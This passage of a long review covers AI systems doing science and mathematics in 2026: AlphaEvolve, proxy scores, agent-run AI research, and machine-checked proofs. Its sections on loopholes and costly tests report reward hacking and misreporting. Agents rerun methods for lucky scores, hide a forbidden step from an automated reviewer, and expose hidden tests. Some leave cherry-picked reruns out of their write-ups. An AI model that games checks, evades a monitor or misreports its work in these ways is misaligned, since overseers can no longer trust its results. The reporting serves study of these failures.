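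A later result answers most of that concern. Dorfman and Brenner (2026) report in *Empirical Research Assistance (ERA)* that Google's forecasts for flu, COVID-19 and RSV (another respiratory virus) had the best average accuracy over the season on the CDC's public leaderboards. Teams submit these forecasts every week, before anyone knows the outcome. Hospitals can use a better forecast even if it doesn't explain anything about the virus, so Davis was wrong to expect program search to be useless outside mathematics.

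### AlphaEvolve in sequencing, power grids and quantum computing

AlphaEvolve itself has also been used in other sciences. In their May 2026 progress report, Novikov and colleagues describe how it improved DeepConsensus, a Google model that corrects errors from DNA sequencing machines. Such errors can hide real variants, which are places where a person's DNA differs from a reference sequence, or create false ones. The improved model reduced variant detection errors by 30%, but the report gives neither the original error rate nor the test samples, so it is unclear how many variants were affected. A director at the sequencing company PacBio said that the better data might reveal disease-causing mutations that researchers had missed, though researchers would still have to show that a given mutation causes a disease.

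The power-grid result concerns AC optimal power flow, the problem of deciding how much each generator should produce to meet demand at the lowest cost while keeping voltages and power lines within their limits. Exact calculations are slow, so Google had trained a neural network to propose solutions quickly. At first only 14% of its solutions were feasible, meaning that they obeyed all the constraints, and the rest needed repair. After AlphaEvolve's changes, more than 88% were feasible.

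Feasibility is easy to verify because a program can substitute a proposed solution into the equations. In that respect the problem resembles the mathematical ones. But a feasible solution may still be expensive, and the report does not give the costs of the new solutions. The equations are also only a model of the grid, so a solution that satisfies them could still be unsafe if the model is inaccurate.

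*Quantum computation of molecular geometry via many-body nuclear spin echoes* (2025) describes the third result in detail. To simulate a molecule on a quantum computer, researchers need a circuit, a sequence of elementary operations that approximates how the molecule changes over time. Longer circuits can be more accurate in theory, but each operation on a real machine adds noise. AlphaEvolve evolved Python functions that generate a circuit for any time and set of physical parameters. The score was the error in the approximation.

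People provided much of the physics through prompts that included known approximation formulas, the structure of the molecule and advice about the number of operations. Most of the improvement came from prompts that told the model to adjust the interaction strengths and time steps to the parameters it was given. Prompts about the molecule's structure helped the second most. According to Novikov and colleagues, the resulting circuits had a tenth of the error of conventionally optimized ones, which made it possible to run complex molecular simulations on Google's Willow processor. AlphaEvolve improved an important part of the experiment, but researchers designed the experiment and interpreted its results.

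### Scores that stand in for a claim about nature

In mathematics, the score usually measures what people want, such as the number of spheres that fit around another sphere. This is also roughly true for a scheduling rule that frees up computers. But a score on scientific data is often a proxy for what people want.

The single-cell score, for example, is meant to measure how well a program removes technical differences while keeping biological ones. The referee who called the gain modest also pointed out that the benchmark's cell types come from groups found by other models, with no clear ground truth. A program could therefore raise its score by reproducing those models' mistakes. Correcting for differences between patients may also remove real biological differences.

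Another ERA program, which Dorfman and Brenner describe, estimates carbon dioxide in the atmosphere every 10 minutes from weather-satellite data. The satellite that measures the gas in detail returns to each place only every 16 days, so most of the estimates cannot be checked against its measurements. The estimates show expected patterns, such as higher levels over Los Angeles and a dip during the day as plants absorb the gas. These patterns are reassuring, but they do not confirm the value at a particular place and time.

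In *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026) used a simulated zebrafish larva to test whether a high score means that a program has found the real mechanism. Other researchers had programmed the larva's nervous system, so the team knew exactly how its 36 neural units worked and could compare ERA's programs with the actual mechanism.

The simulated fish saw four patterns of moving stripes. ERA used recordings from three of the patterns to search for a program that predicts the units' activity from their earlier activity and what the fish sees. On new recordings from the same three patterns, the best program's error was almost ten times lower than that of standard forecasting methods. On the fourth pattern, its predictions were much worse.

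The program also had the wrong circuit. In the simulated fish, one layer of units responds to signals from an earlier layer. In the program, the units in the later layer mostly drove one another, which was enough to predict familiar patterns. Testing on held-out data did not reveal the error because the held-out recordings were too similar to the ones used in the search.

Lueckmann and colleagues then gave ERA a wiring diagram that showed which units were connected, but not how strongly, or whether one unit excited or inhibited another. The best program from this search predicted the fourth pattern far better. It also recovered the correct pattern of excitation and inhibition, and reduced the error in the connections by a factor of more than 30. Both searches used the same score, so the improvement came from knowledge of the anatomy.

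A badly chosen task can make the correct model score worse than a wrong one. When the team ran the true circuit without any visual input, it predicted the recordings worse than a simple rule that activity would stay at its recent average, because the circuit goes quiet without input and the recordings came from a fish watching stripes. A search that scored programs this way would have rejected the correct one. In a real animal, researchers might not notice the mistake, because they do not have the true circuit to compare with.

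This study also came up in a dispute in *Peer Review File*. A referee objected that five of ERA's six tasks were about prediction, and that the results showed engineering and optimization instead of genuine scientific discovery. The team replied by citing the zebrafish study and work on gravitational radiation from cosmic strings, which are hypothetical defects in space. In the cosmic string work, ERA had found six ways to derive an exact solution to an integral that people had solved only approximately. Its evaluator compared each proposed formula with precise numerical values. This is a real discovery, but a mathematical one whose answer is easy to verify. The zebrafish study is closer to what the referee wanted, although ERA found the mechanism only after people had supplied the wiring diagram.

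A stand-in score can also become less reliable as a search goes on. In *The Little Scientist*, Smith (2026) had a language model write a program to find DNA motifs, the short patterns that certain proteins bind to. Smith scored each program on how well its motifs distinguished sequences with real binding sites from decoys, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. On data for 132 proteins, the model's program scored 0.842, compared with 0.803 for the standard tool, STREME, and ran 11 times as fast. The search cost a few hundred dollars, so useful results outside mathematics do not require Google's resources.

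Smith's framework made the model state a hypothesis, predict the result and explain any difference, as a scientist might. To find out whether these steps helped, Smith ran many more searches on a smaller benchmark of 15 synthetic cases, then tested the programs on real genomic data for 53 proteins. In one search, a program from the middle of the run scored 0.844 on the real data, but a later program, optimized further for the synthetic cases, scored 0.699. In another group of searches, the score on real data rose from 0.859 to 0.874. Smith could not tell from the synthetic score alone whether performance on real data was improving or getting worse.

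### What people still did

People chose the question for each of ERA's tasks before the search began. The team picked problems relevant to active research and useful to at least one of the paper's authors. Other scientists had collected the cell data and the brain recordings, and hospitals had reported their admissions. Research communities had built most of the benchmarks, including the rules for comparing methods.

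No benchmark existed for the integrals, so the team built one, using Gemini to convert formulas from a reference book into code and choose values for their parameters. People then checked the results by hand, which limited the collection to 38 integrals. After the searches, experts read the programs to see whether each followed the requested methods and to work out why some did better.

Aygün and colleagues told the referees that a large part of scientific reasoning is getting to the right question, and that ERA helps with this but doesn't cover all of it. They acknowledge in the supplement that inventing a score for a new kind of problem takes expertise and creativity. If a program scores well but misses the scientific goal, the user has to notice and change the score.

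Software is beginning to take over some of this work. In *CVEvolve*, Du, Yin and colleagues (2026) describe a system from Argonne National Laboratory that develops programs for processing scientific images, such as X-ray images. Users describe the task and the measure of quality in ordinary language, and an AI agent writes the evaluator. A separate agent can test each candidate program on data withheld from the search. These tests helped the team identify programs that worked better on new images than later, over-optimized ones. Scientists still have to provide the images and decide what counts as a good result.

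## Research tasks where the score is faulty, costly or missing

If the limited claim is right, AI systems should succeed less often when the score has loopholes, when each test is expensive, or when nobody knows how to write a score. Much of the evidence from 2026 comes from AI research. In most of these studies, the research is done by an agent, meaning a language model that repeatedly runs code, reads the results and chooses what to do next.

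### Loopholes

Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve sometimes raised its score by exploiting a flaw in the setup instead of solving the problem, which they call a "cheating phenomenon". In some cases, a condition had to hold everywhere, such as a function never being negative, but the evaluator checked it only at certain points. In others, the setup relied on a cheap language model, whose answers were sometimes wrong.

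An evaluator that checks a condition only at certain points can accept invalid answers. Suppose the task is to find a function x² + bx + c that is never negative between 0 and 1 and has the lowest possible average there. The best valid answer is (x − 0.5)², with an average of about 0.083. An evaluator that tests only the points 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 will also accept (x − 0.5)² − 0.01, which is zero at 0.4 and 0.6 and positive at the other four points. Its average is about 0.073, but it equals −0.01 at 0.5, which breaks the rule. A search that rewards low averages will tend towards such functions because their averages are lower than that of any valid function.

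Testing more points shrinks the loophole but doesn't close it. A safe fix also uses the slope, which for these functions never exceeds 1 in size when x is between 0 and 1. So at any x in that range, the function can be lower than its value at the nearest test point by at most the distance to that point. With 1,001 evenly spaced points, that distance is at most 0.0005, so the evaluator can require a value of at least 0.0005 at every test point. This rejects (x − 0.5)² but accepts (x − 0.5)² + 0.0005, which is almost as good and certainly valid.

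In mathematics, a loophole in the scoring program mostly wastes computing time, since anyone can check the final object again with a stricter program. Random error in a score is harder to correct. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, used program search to look for ways to reduce bad behaviour, such as deception, in small language models. The search relied on agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 instead of single requests to a model. Each agent wrote a program that trained the small model, an evaluator scored the trained model, and a shared leaderboard showed which programs did best.

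A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods as cheating. In 26 of these cases, the agent had rerun an unchanged method to get a higher score by luck, which one agent called "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". If the random error has a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten such runs will score about 1.5 points too high on average. In other cases, agents built training data that copied a benchmark's format, or hid a forbidden step from the automated reviewer that had to approve their code. Chen and colleagues excluded all the flagged methods. They also chose among the leading methods using a benchmark the agents had never seen, and then tested the chosen one with a separate audit.

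Some newer models are more prone to this. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI systems, detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one software task, the model put code in its trial submissions that revealed the hidden tests. METR warned that its measurement of the model's ability depended heavily on how it treated such attempts. An evaluator that was good enough for one model may therefore need fixing before people use it with a newer one.

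### When every test is a training run

AlphaEvolve can work through thousands of bad suggestions because most of them take little computation to reject. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a task where tests took much more. The research group Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to invent a technique for post-training, the stage that improves a language model after its initial training on text. Success could be measured by training a model with the new technique and comparing it with one trained by a strong existing method. Each system had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access, and had to think of ideas, program them, analyse the experiments and decide when to stop.

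Epoch AI compared the results with SDPO, a technique from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), a human-written paper that neither system had seen. In standard reinforcement learning for code, a model receives one number per attempt, which does not show which step went wrong. SDPO also uses written feedback, such as error messages. The same model re-evaluates its attempt with the feedback in view, and the difference this makes to each part of the answer becomes the training signal.

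On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's technique achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it slowed training considerably. The figure fell to 15% when Epoch AI compared results at similar training times and excluded improvements that broke the task's rules. Even that gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the luckiest results, as some of Chen's agents did. Fable 5's notes describe its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's did not mention them at all. This kind of cheating is harder to catch when tests are expensive, because checking whether a gain is real means paying for more training runs.

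The cost of testing and a lack of ideas could each help explain the failure. A lack of ideas cannot be the whole explanation, because systems that knew about SDPO also struggled to make it work. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, probably had the SDPO paper in their training data. Astra scored highest of all the systems with a method based on a partial reconstruction of SDPO, which it did not credit, so knowing the idea helped at least one system. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several negative experiments. Neither model matched the original, and the older Fable 5 also fell short when Epoch AI gave it the text of the paper.

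Epoch AI also allowed each system a fairly large total budget, about 3,000 GPU-hours. That is 40 times what Chen's agents used for each kind of bad behaviour, where they tried roughly 150 methods with half an hour of training each. But the number of tests matters more than the total, and 3,000 GPU-hours is enough for 6,000 half-hour runs or only 60 runs of 50 hours. With 6,000 runs, a system can try a hundred versions of a promising idea. With 60, it has to judge whether a bad first result means that the idea is wrong or that the code is, and Fable 5.1 apparently judged this badly. Long runs and poor judgement are therefore parts of the same explanation, because a system that can run many tests has less need of good judgement.

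Fable 5 did much better at the CIFAR speedrun, where the aim is to train an image classifier to 94% accuracy on a single GPU as quickly as possible, so each test is short. The blog post *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* reports that the model achieved the best result so far and also gamed the rules. The contrast fits the limited claim, but speeding up an existing program is also easier than inventing a general technique.

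### Ten kinds of bad behaviour with a score

Chen and colleagues chose ten problems that researchers already knew how to measure. Besides deception, they included sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief), inventing facts, and obeying harmful requests in disguise. Each problem had three to five benchmarks. The score on each was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

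(new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half the gap. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is the nth root of the product of n shares. Shares of 0.9, 0.9 and 0 have an ordinary average of 0.6 but a geometric mean of 0, so a method could not score well if it neglected one benchmark. The evaluator also rejected any method that significantly harmed the model's general abilities.

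On all ten problems, the leading method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had not seen. The improvements also carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. But when the agents could optimize only one benchmark, the result did not generalize. This is unusually direct evidence that scoring quality is linked to success, because it comes from varying the benchmarks within one experimental setup.

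The comparison with people is less direct. Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety, who had up to eight hours to develop each one. The ideas covered seven of the ten problems, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. But the researchers could not test or revise their ideas, while the agents received a score after every attempt.

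Taking the best of many attempts also overstates the agents' performance. If 150 equally good methods had scores with a random error of one point, the highest would be about 2.6 points too high. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias and suggest that agents can supply promising methods at scale for people to refine.

Agents that started from the human ideas in 30 runs did no better than agents that chose their own direction in another 30. The agents were not especially original. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own corrected answers, which built on published work. The source of the first idea apparently matters little when a system can test 150 variations. The choice of idea mattered much more in Epoch AI's task.

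People still chose the ten problems and validated the benchmarks. Chen and colleagues point out that a new or rare kind of bad behaviour may have no benchmark, so the agents would have nothing to optimize. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that the danger in such cases is worse than a lack of progress. Convincing results may contain serious errors that neither people nor agents notice, making everyone falsely confident that an AI system is safe.

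### Choosing between proposals

Before a study has been run, the only available score is someone's opinion of the plan. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether language models share the opinions of experienced AI safety researchers. They had a model write 135 research proposals and asked ten researchers to rate them. The benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals, and the model being tested has to say which proposal in each pair the researchers preferred.

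Claude Fable 5 did best, choosing the preferred proposal 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. With 92 pairs, a model that guessed would usually score between 40% and 60%, and all the other models scored within that range. Baig and colleagues tested 19 models, and the best of 19 guessers would be expected to score close to 60%. Fable 5's result may not be pure luck, because its score rose from 48% to 60% when it had more time to reason.

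Some of the errors look fixable. Reversing the order of two proposals changed a model's estimated probability by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed that question, accuracy rose by 17 points in a test of only 18 pairs.

The figure for people also needs care, because the benchmark covers the cases where experts agree most. At first, the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, barely above chance. Agreement reached 68% after they had discussed their differences in pairs and Baig and colleagues had kept only the judgements made with strong confidence. Requiring a clear difference between the two ratings raised it to the final 77%. Experts' opinion of an ordinary pair is therefore a poor score for people or machines to learn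 from.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) judges AI research proposals by comparing them with later publications as well as by expert opinion. Six models read the literature up to 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals in four research areas, which the study compared with papers people published in 2026. The models chose the same tasks and methods as human researchers but rarely arrived at the same concrete approach. An idea that nobody else had could still be excellent, but when experts reviewed proposals and papers without knowing which were which, the proposals that resembled no human paper did worst. The AI proposals came closest to the papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success, which only an experiment can establish.

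### Whole research projects

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested AI agents on complete research projects. They gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was how to control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when new data differ from what a model for tables can handle. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for the language model and more money for GPUs. An author of each original paper then reviewed the agent's paper as if for the conference.

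| Criterion | Personas | Data in tables |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Significance | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Originality | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Overall | 2 of 6 (reject) | 1 of 6 (strong reject) |

The agents did all the research engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken GPU environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People fixed one fault in the software around the model, extended the deadline by a day and asked for more readable drafts. Before the runs, nine of the 11 colleagues who answered a question about technical problems had expected the agents to hit errors they could not resolve. Engineering offers frequent feedback, such as the error message from a crashed program, so the limited claim predicts this success.

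The agents' first hypotheses resembled those of the original authors, but the agents dropped them after small, weak experiments. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they did not work, and concluded that no such signal would. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called that conclusion "a huge leap".

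Even here, the agents could get a rough score by sending their drafts to AI reviewers. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that human experts later made. But it listed the fatal flaws alongside minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the study. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable AI reviewer could be used to train better researchers. Their data cannot show whether this one was reliable, because a reviewer that rejected everything would also have been right both times.

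They found no significant cheating. The agents dropped their attractive initial claims when the evidence went against them, whereas the agents in Epoch AI's study inflated their results. One possible reason is that only Epoch AI's agents had a score to raise, although the models and instructions also differed.

Two projects are a small sample. The reviewers also had their own solutions in mind and knew that an AI system had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and saw nearly all the same failures. Some of those failures had nothing to do with missing scores. Both papers exceeded the conference's nine-page limit, which a program can check instantly, and both agents left more than half of their $3,000 unspent although they could see the balance.

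### Where the pattern does not fit

Across these studies, success mostly falls as scoring gets worse, which is what the limited claim predicts. But tasks with good scoring are also usually narrower and better understood, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of scoring. Reducing sycophancy on known benchmarks would probably be easier than writing an original paper even if both had a perfect evaluator. The experiment with a single benchmark is stronger evidence because it kept the kind of task the same.

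Agents can also make progress with an AI-generated score, which is far from a mechanical check. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The score came from Petri, an automated audit that places a model in simulated situations designed to provoke bad behaviour. In about 60 hours, the agent raised the score to 65% using only about 2,400 training examples. The released model, after Anthropic's full training, scored 72%. Chen and colleagues caution that such audits are only a stand-in for how a model behaves in real use.

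Political science provides a clearer exception. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, compared AI research plans with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. No program can measure the true quality of a study design, so the simplest form of the limited claim would not predict success at either task. Models may be better at design because textbooks and published criticism explain at length how to design a sound study, while few sources explain how to recognize a question worth years of work.

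AI's judgement about experiments may also be improving quickly. According to analyses cited by Hall and Myers, AI's ability to direct its own research has doubled every three months since December 2025 and now exceeds an expert baseline. If that holds up, systems will need fewer tests to make a discovery, and program search will become affordable for some problems where it is now too expensive, even if the tests get no cheaper.

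## General-purpose models on open problems in 2026

AlphaEvolve's mathematical results were mostly small improvements to known bounds. It slightly improved on the best known answer to 23 of the 67 problems that Georgiev and colleagues tried, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). It matched the best known answer to 36 and fell short on the other eight. The biggest results of 2026 were proofs, and most of them came from general-purpose language models, which people also use to write software and documents.

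The strong claim is that science can be automated before general intelligence arrives, so it matters which kind of system made these discoveries. The claim would have more support if specialized search loops had stayed ahead, because machines would then seem able to make discoveries while remaining limited at most other work. If general models overtook them, discovery may have arrived together with broader ability.

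### A proof checker gives no score to climb

Program search relies on scores that show when candidates are improving. A proof checker such as Lean's only accepts or rejects a proof. It takes a theorem and a proof with every step written in a formal language, and tests whether each step follows from the axioms, definitions and what has already been proved.

A simple example is the theorem that the sum of two even numbers is even. If a and b are even, there are whole numbers k and m with a = 2k and b = 2m. Then a + b = 2(k + m), which is even. Lean accepts this proof once the author has written out every step. If the last step is missing, Lean shows what remains unproved, but not how hard it will be to prove.

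The number of gaps in a proof doesn't show how close it is to being finished. A proof with one gap may be nearly complete or not even started, because the gap can be the entire statement to be proved. The agents that packed spheres in 11 dimensions could measure their progress by how much the overlap shrank. A half-finished proof has no such measure, so the language model has to judge whether the approach is worth continuing. Romera-Paredes and colleagues excluded theorem proving from FunSearch for this reason.

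One remedy is to divide the proof into many smaller theorems and check each separately. In August 2026 Anthropic had a team of Claude agents write a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which took eleven days. The agents kept a map of which theorems depended on which and, according to Anthropic, used it to decide what to prove next. The only mathematics people wrote was the one-line statement of the goal. But Fermat's Last Theorem had already been proved, so the literature contained a route to it. For an open problem, nobody knows in advance which smaller theorems will be useful, and a hundred verified ones may not help solve it.

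A checker also can't verify that the formal statement matches what its author meant. If someone formalized the theorem above as "any number added to itself is even", Lean would accept a proof of that much weaker fact. Yates (2026) points out in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* that formalization does not make human scrutiny redundant. In a large release of AI-written mathematics by OpenAI in October, about 38 of 290 machine-checked files (13%) did not state the theorem their paper claimed, according to Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026). The problem resembles a loophole in an evaluator, but it is easier to find because people need to read only the statement and its definitions, not the proof.

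### AlphaProof Nexus and the Erdős problems

AlphaProof Nexus, from Google DeepMind, is the closest of the 2026 systems to AlphaEvolve. George Tsoukalas and colleagues use language models to propose proof strategies and Lean to verify each step, according to The Brief's *AI finally solves some math problems mathematicians couldn't* (2026). SMC España's *Diseñan AlphaProof Nexus, una nueva herramienta de IA para abordar demostraciones matemáticas* (2026) reports that the system solved nine of the 353 open problems posed by Paul Erdős that it attempted. It also proved 44 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences. *Science* published the work in October, about five months after the preprint.

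Nine out of 353 is a success rate of 2.5%. Without a checker, someone might have had to read about 39 plausible proofs to find each correct one. Lean rejects the incorrect ones without using an expert's time, so a system that usually fails can still be useful. AlphaEvolve benefits from automatic checking in the same way, although its failed programs still receive a score.

Lean does not check whether a result is new. Of 32 AI solutions to Erdős problems that Terence Tao has tracked, 14 were in earlier papers, according to Novaknown. Still, a tally that includes the failures is better evidence of a system's ability than a list of successes. Pablo Haya, a language-technology researcher in Madrid, told SMC España that the main value of AlphaProof Nexus was its systematic, open method, because the leading AI companies had almost monopolized this ability until then.

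Other specialized provers were strong early in the year. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) lists two, AxiomProver and the open-source Numina-Lean-Agent, that solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition for university students. AxiomProver had also proved open research conjectures. But general models were already supplying ideas for research problems. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes a system that formalized two papers on Erdős problems in Lean. An agent built on Gemini Deep Think had solved the main problem in one paper on its own, and output from GPT-5.4 Pro had suggested the method in the other. LeanMarathon formalized all seven target theorems by way of 258 smaller results. Aristotle, a commercial agent built specifically for Lean, failed on both papers after tens of hours.

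### The Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann's hypothesis of 1859 is that every zero of the zeta function has a real part of exactly 1/2, except the zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The zeta function is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … wherever that sum is finite, and has a standard extension to other complex numbers s.

These zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and the usual smooth estimate is about 130 too high. The hypothesis implies that the error at a million is at most about 550 and grows only slightly faster than the square root of the range.

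In August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported that a staff member had asked an unreleased research version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. Claude did not settle it, but it raised the proven minimum share of zeros that obey the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. It worked in two sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's ordinary programming tool, and used 31 million tokens, the word fragments that language models process. People and the proof assistant Lean both checked the result. A search program could not have used this percentage as a score to improve, because each new value needs its own proof. Even a proof of 100% would not have settled the hypothesis, since infinitely many exceptions can still make up 0% of the zeros.

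In October an OpenAI paper proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which is weaker than the Riemann hypothesis and says that no zero of the zeta function has a real part above some fixed number less than 1. Human experts have since worked through the proof, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

The full proof, which also covers a generalized form of the hypothesis, came on November 20 from Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude. In an account quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge says he had been trying to combine two ideas in a simplified setting and found the corresponding setting for the real problem. From there, he writes, Claude "far outpaced" him.

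He describes the argument as a descendant of one by Stepanov, who handled an analogous problem with polynomials in place of whole numbers. Stepanov bounded the number of solutions to an equation by building a polynomial with a repeated zero at each solution. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if it has a tenfold zero at every solution, there can be at most 100 solutions. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a repeated zero, so Alpöge and Claude instead used chains of theta lifts, which are operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Claude proposed using a chain of √X steps for a sum over prime powers up to X, or a thousand steps when X is a million.

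Alpöge works for the company that makes Claude, so his estimate of Claude's share of the work warrants some caution. Konstantin Kakaes writes in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* that the result, unlike other recent AI results, seems to have required the expertise of the person guiding the model. According to the summary of Kakaes's reporting in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), Alpöge worked repeatedly with Claude over months, whereas most of the results in OpenAI's October release came from a single prompt. Published counts of the results in that release range from 377 to 722.

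Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, with no conventional paper. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day later. They used four tests that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posted eight days before the announcement:

- The formal statement has to be the real Riemann hypothesis. It came from Mathlib, Lean's shared mathematical library, where experts had already vetted it.
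- The code has to compile. Dozens of people ran it and got the same output.
- The code has to prove that exact statement. Two independent programs compared the proved theorem with Mathlib's version.
- The proof has to be valid. Several checkers in different programming languages accepted it, including two that come with their own formal proof, based on set theory, that they cannot accept a false one.

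The certificate shows that the hypothesis is true, but not why. Torres notes that written versions of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. One expert told Quanta Magazine that the outline in Alpöge's announcement read "like it was written by an insane person", and that the Lean code was the only reason to take it seriously. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page draft guide written with three AI systems. It reduces the hypothesis to 13 simpler-looking statements but does not fully prove any of them. A shortened version of the Lean proof followed on November 25, but mathematicians will probably need much longer to extract the ideas.

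### The invariant subspace problem

The proof that Anthropic released on December 2 is far easier to read. It concerns linear operators, which are rules for transforming vectors. A subspace is invariant if the operator never moves a vector out of it. In a finite-dimensional space with complex coordinates, some line through the origin is always invariant, as *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) explains.

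In infinitely many dimensions, an operator may have no line that it maps into itself. The operator that shifts every sequence one place to the right, turning (x₁, x₂, x₃, …) into (0, x₁, x₂, …), has no such line, but the sequences that begin with 0 form a larger invariant subspace. Mathematicians wanted to know whether every bounded operator on a Hilbert space, the infinite-dimensional setting closest to ordinary geometry, has a closed invariant subspace other than zero and the whole space. A closed subspace contains the limits of its own convergent sequences. Per Enflo and Charles Read had found operators without such a subspace in the 1980s, but only in more general spaces.

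An internal research version of Claude built an operator on a Hilbert space that has no nontrivial closed invariant subspace. Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed the argument and improved its presentation, according to *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026). The paper is five pages long. Its Lean version has 3,753 lines, and the Riemann proof is about 4,500 times as long. The mathematician Cătălin Badea published an explanation of the construction within days.

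Go Check Yourself rebuilt the proof and ran it through three checkers. It then tested whether the statement was the right one by deleting the word "closed", which makes the result false. Without that word, the finite linear combinations of any nonzero vector and its images under repeated application of the operator form an invariant subspace that is always smaller than the whole space, though usually not closed. Lean correctly rejected the altered proof. The theorem also contradicts two preprints from 2023, one by Enflo, that claimed the opposite answer.

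Claude's operator is an explicit object, like the sphere arrangements, but no evaluator could have scored it by testing cases. There are infinitely many subspaces to rule out, so the operator is convincing only with a proof.

### Where the lead went

By the end of 2026, general-purpose models were ahead on the most famous theorems, but the division between general and specialized systems is not always clear. In September OpenAI proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe moving fluids, can break down, and Lean certified the proof. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* attributes the result to an internal OpenAI model, but Haya describes it as the work of models specialized in mathematics, with thousands of agents cooperating.

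Program search remained useful despite these proofs. AlphaEvolve was still helping to improve the matrix multiplication exponent in August, and the theorem provers were not competing with it on problems of that kind. Some general systems now work in large teams across many fields. Google Research's *Advancing science & engineering with Antigravity's /teamwork* reports results in mathematics, chemistry, systems software and machine learning, all in collaboration with human experts.

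The proofs support the limited claim in one respect, because all the main ones could be checked easily and reliably. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, even the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who took the Riemann proof as a warning of dangerously advanced AI, expected its methods to extend to "anything you can definitely test".

Models can now extend automated verification to new problems. In 2025 mathematicians still had to check the four-dimensional Kakeya proof by hand. Claude has since helped formalize a proof that draws on a large part of modern number theory. Arguments that once took experts months to check may therefore need only a correct formal statement and enough computing time. Some results still can't be fully verified this way. *ProofCouncil* (2026), which describes an agent for open problems, gives a Lean proof of the main growth rate in one Erdős problem, but a sharper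 bound rests on an informal proof. A proof assistant also cannot establish whether a drug is safe, however good the model that uses it.

Models of this kind do much ordinary skilled work, but they are not yet generally competent. Rubinstein used Claude Code to independently check all 175,187 files in the Riemann proof. But the agents Kirgis and colleagues tested did not produce an acceptable research paper, and the models Baig and colleagues tested were worse than people at choosing between research proposals. The research versions of Claude behind the newest proofs may do better. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, raises the possibility that a model could solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

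## What the model, the search loop and the human expert each contribute

A discovery best supports the strong claim if a narrow system made it largely on its own. AlphaEvolve's discoveries came from a general language model, the search loop around it, and people who posed the problems and wrote the evaluators. Researchers have tried to find out how much each matters by removing parts of such systems or replacing them with simpler ones.

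### Taking AlphaEvolve apart

Novikov and colleagues removed parts of AlphaEvolve on two tasks, searching for matrix multiplication schemes and for kissing arrangements. They made five changes:

- Without evolution, every prompt contained the same starting program, so the model could not build on earlier attempts.
- Without context, the prompts left out background on the problem.
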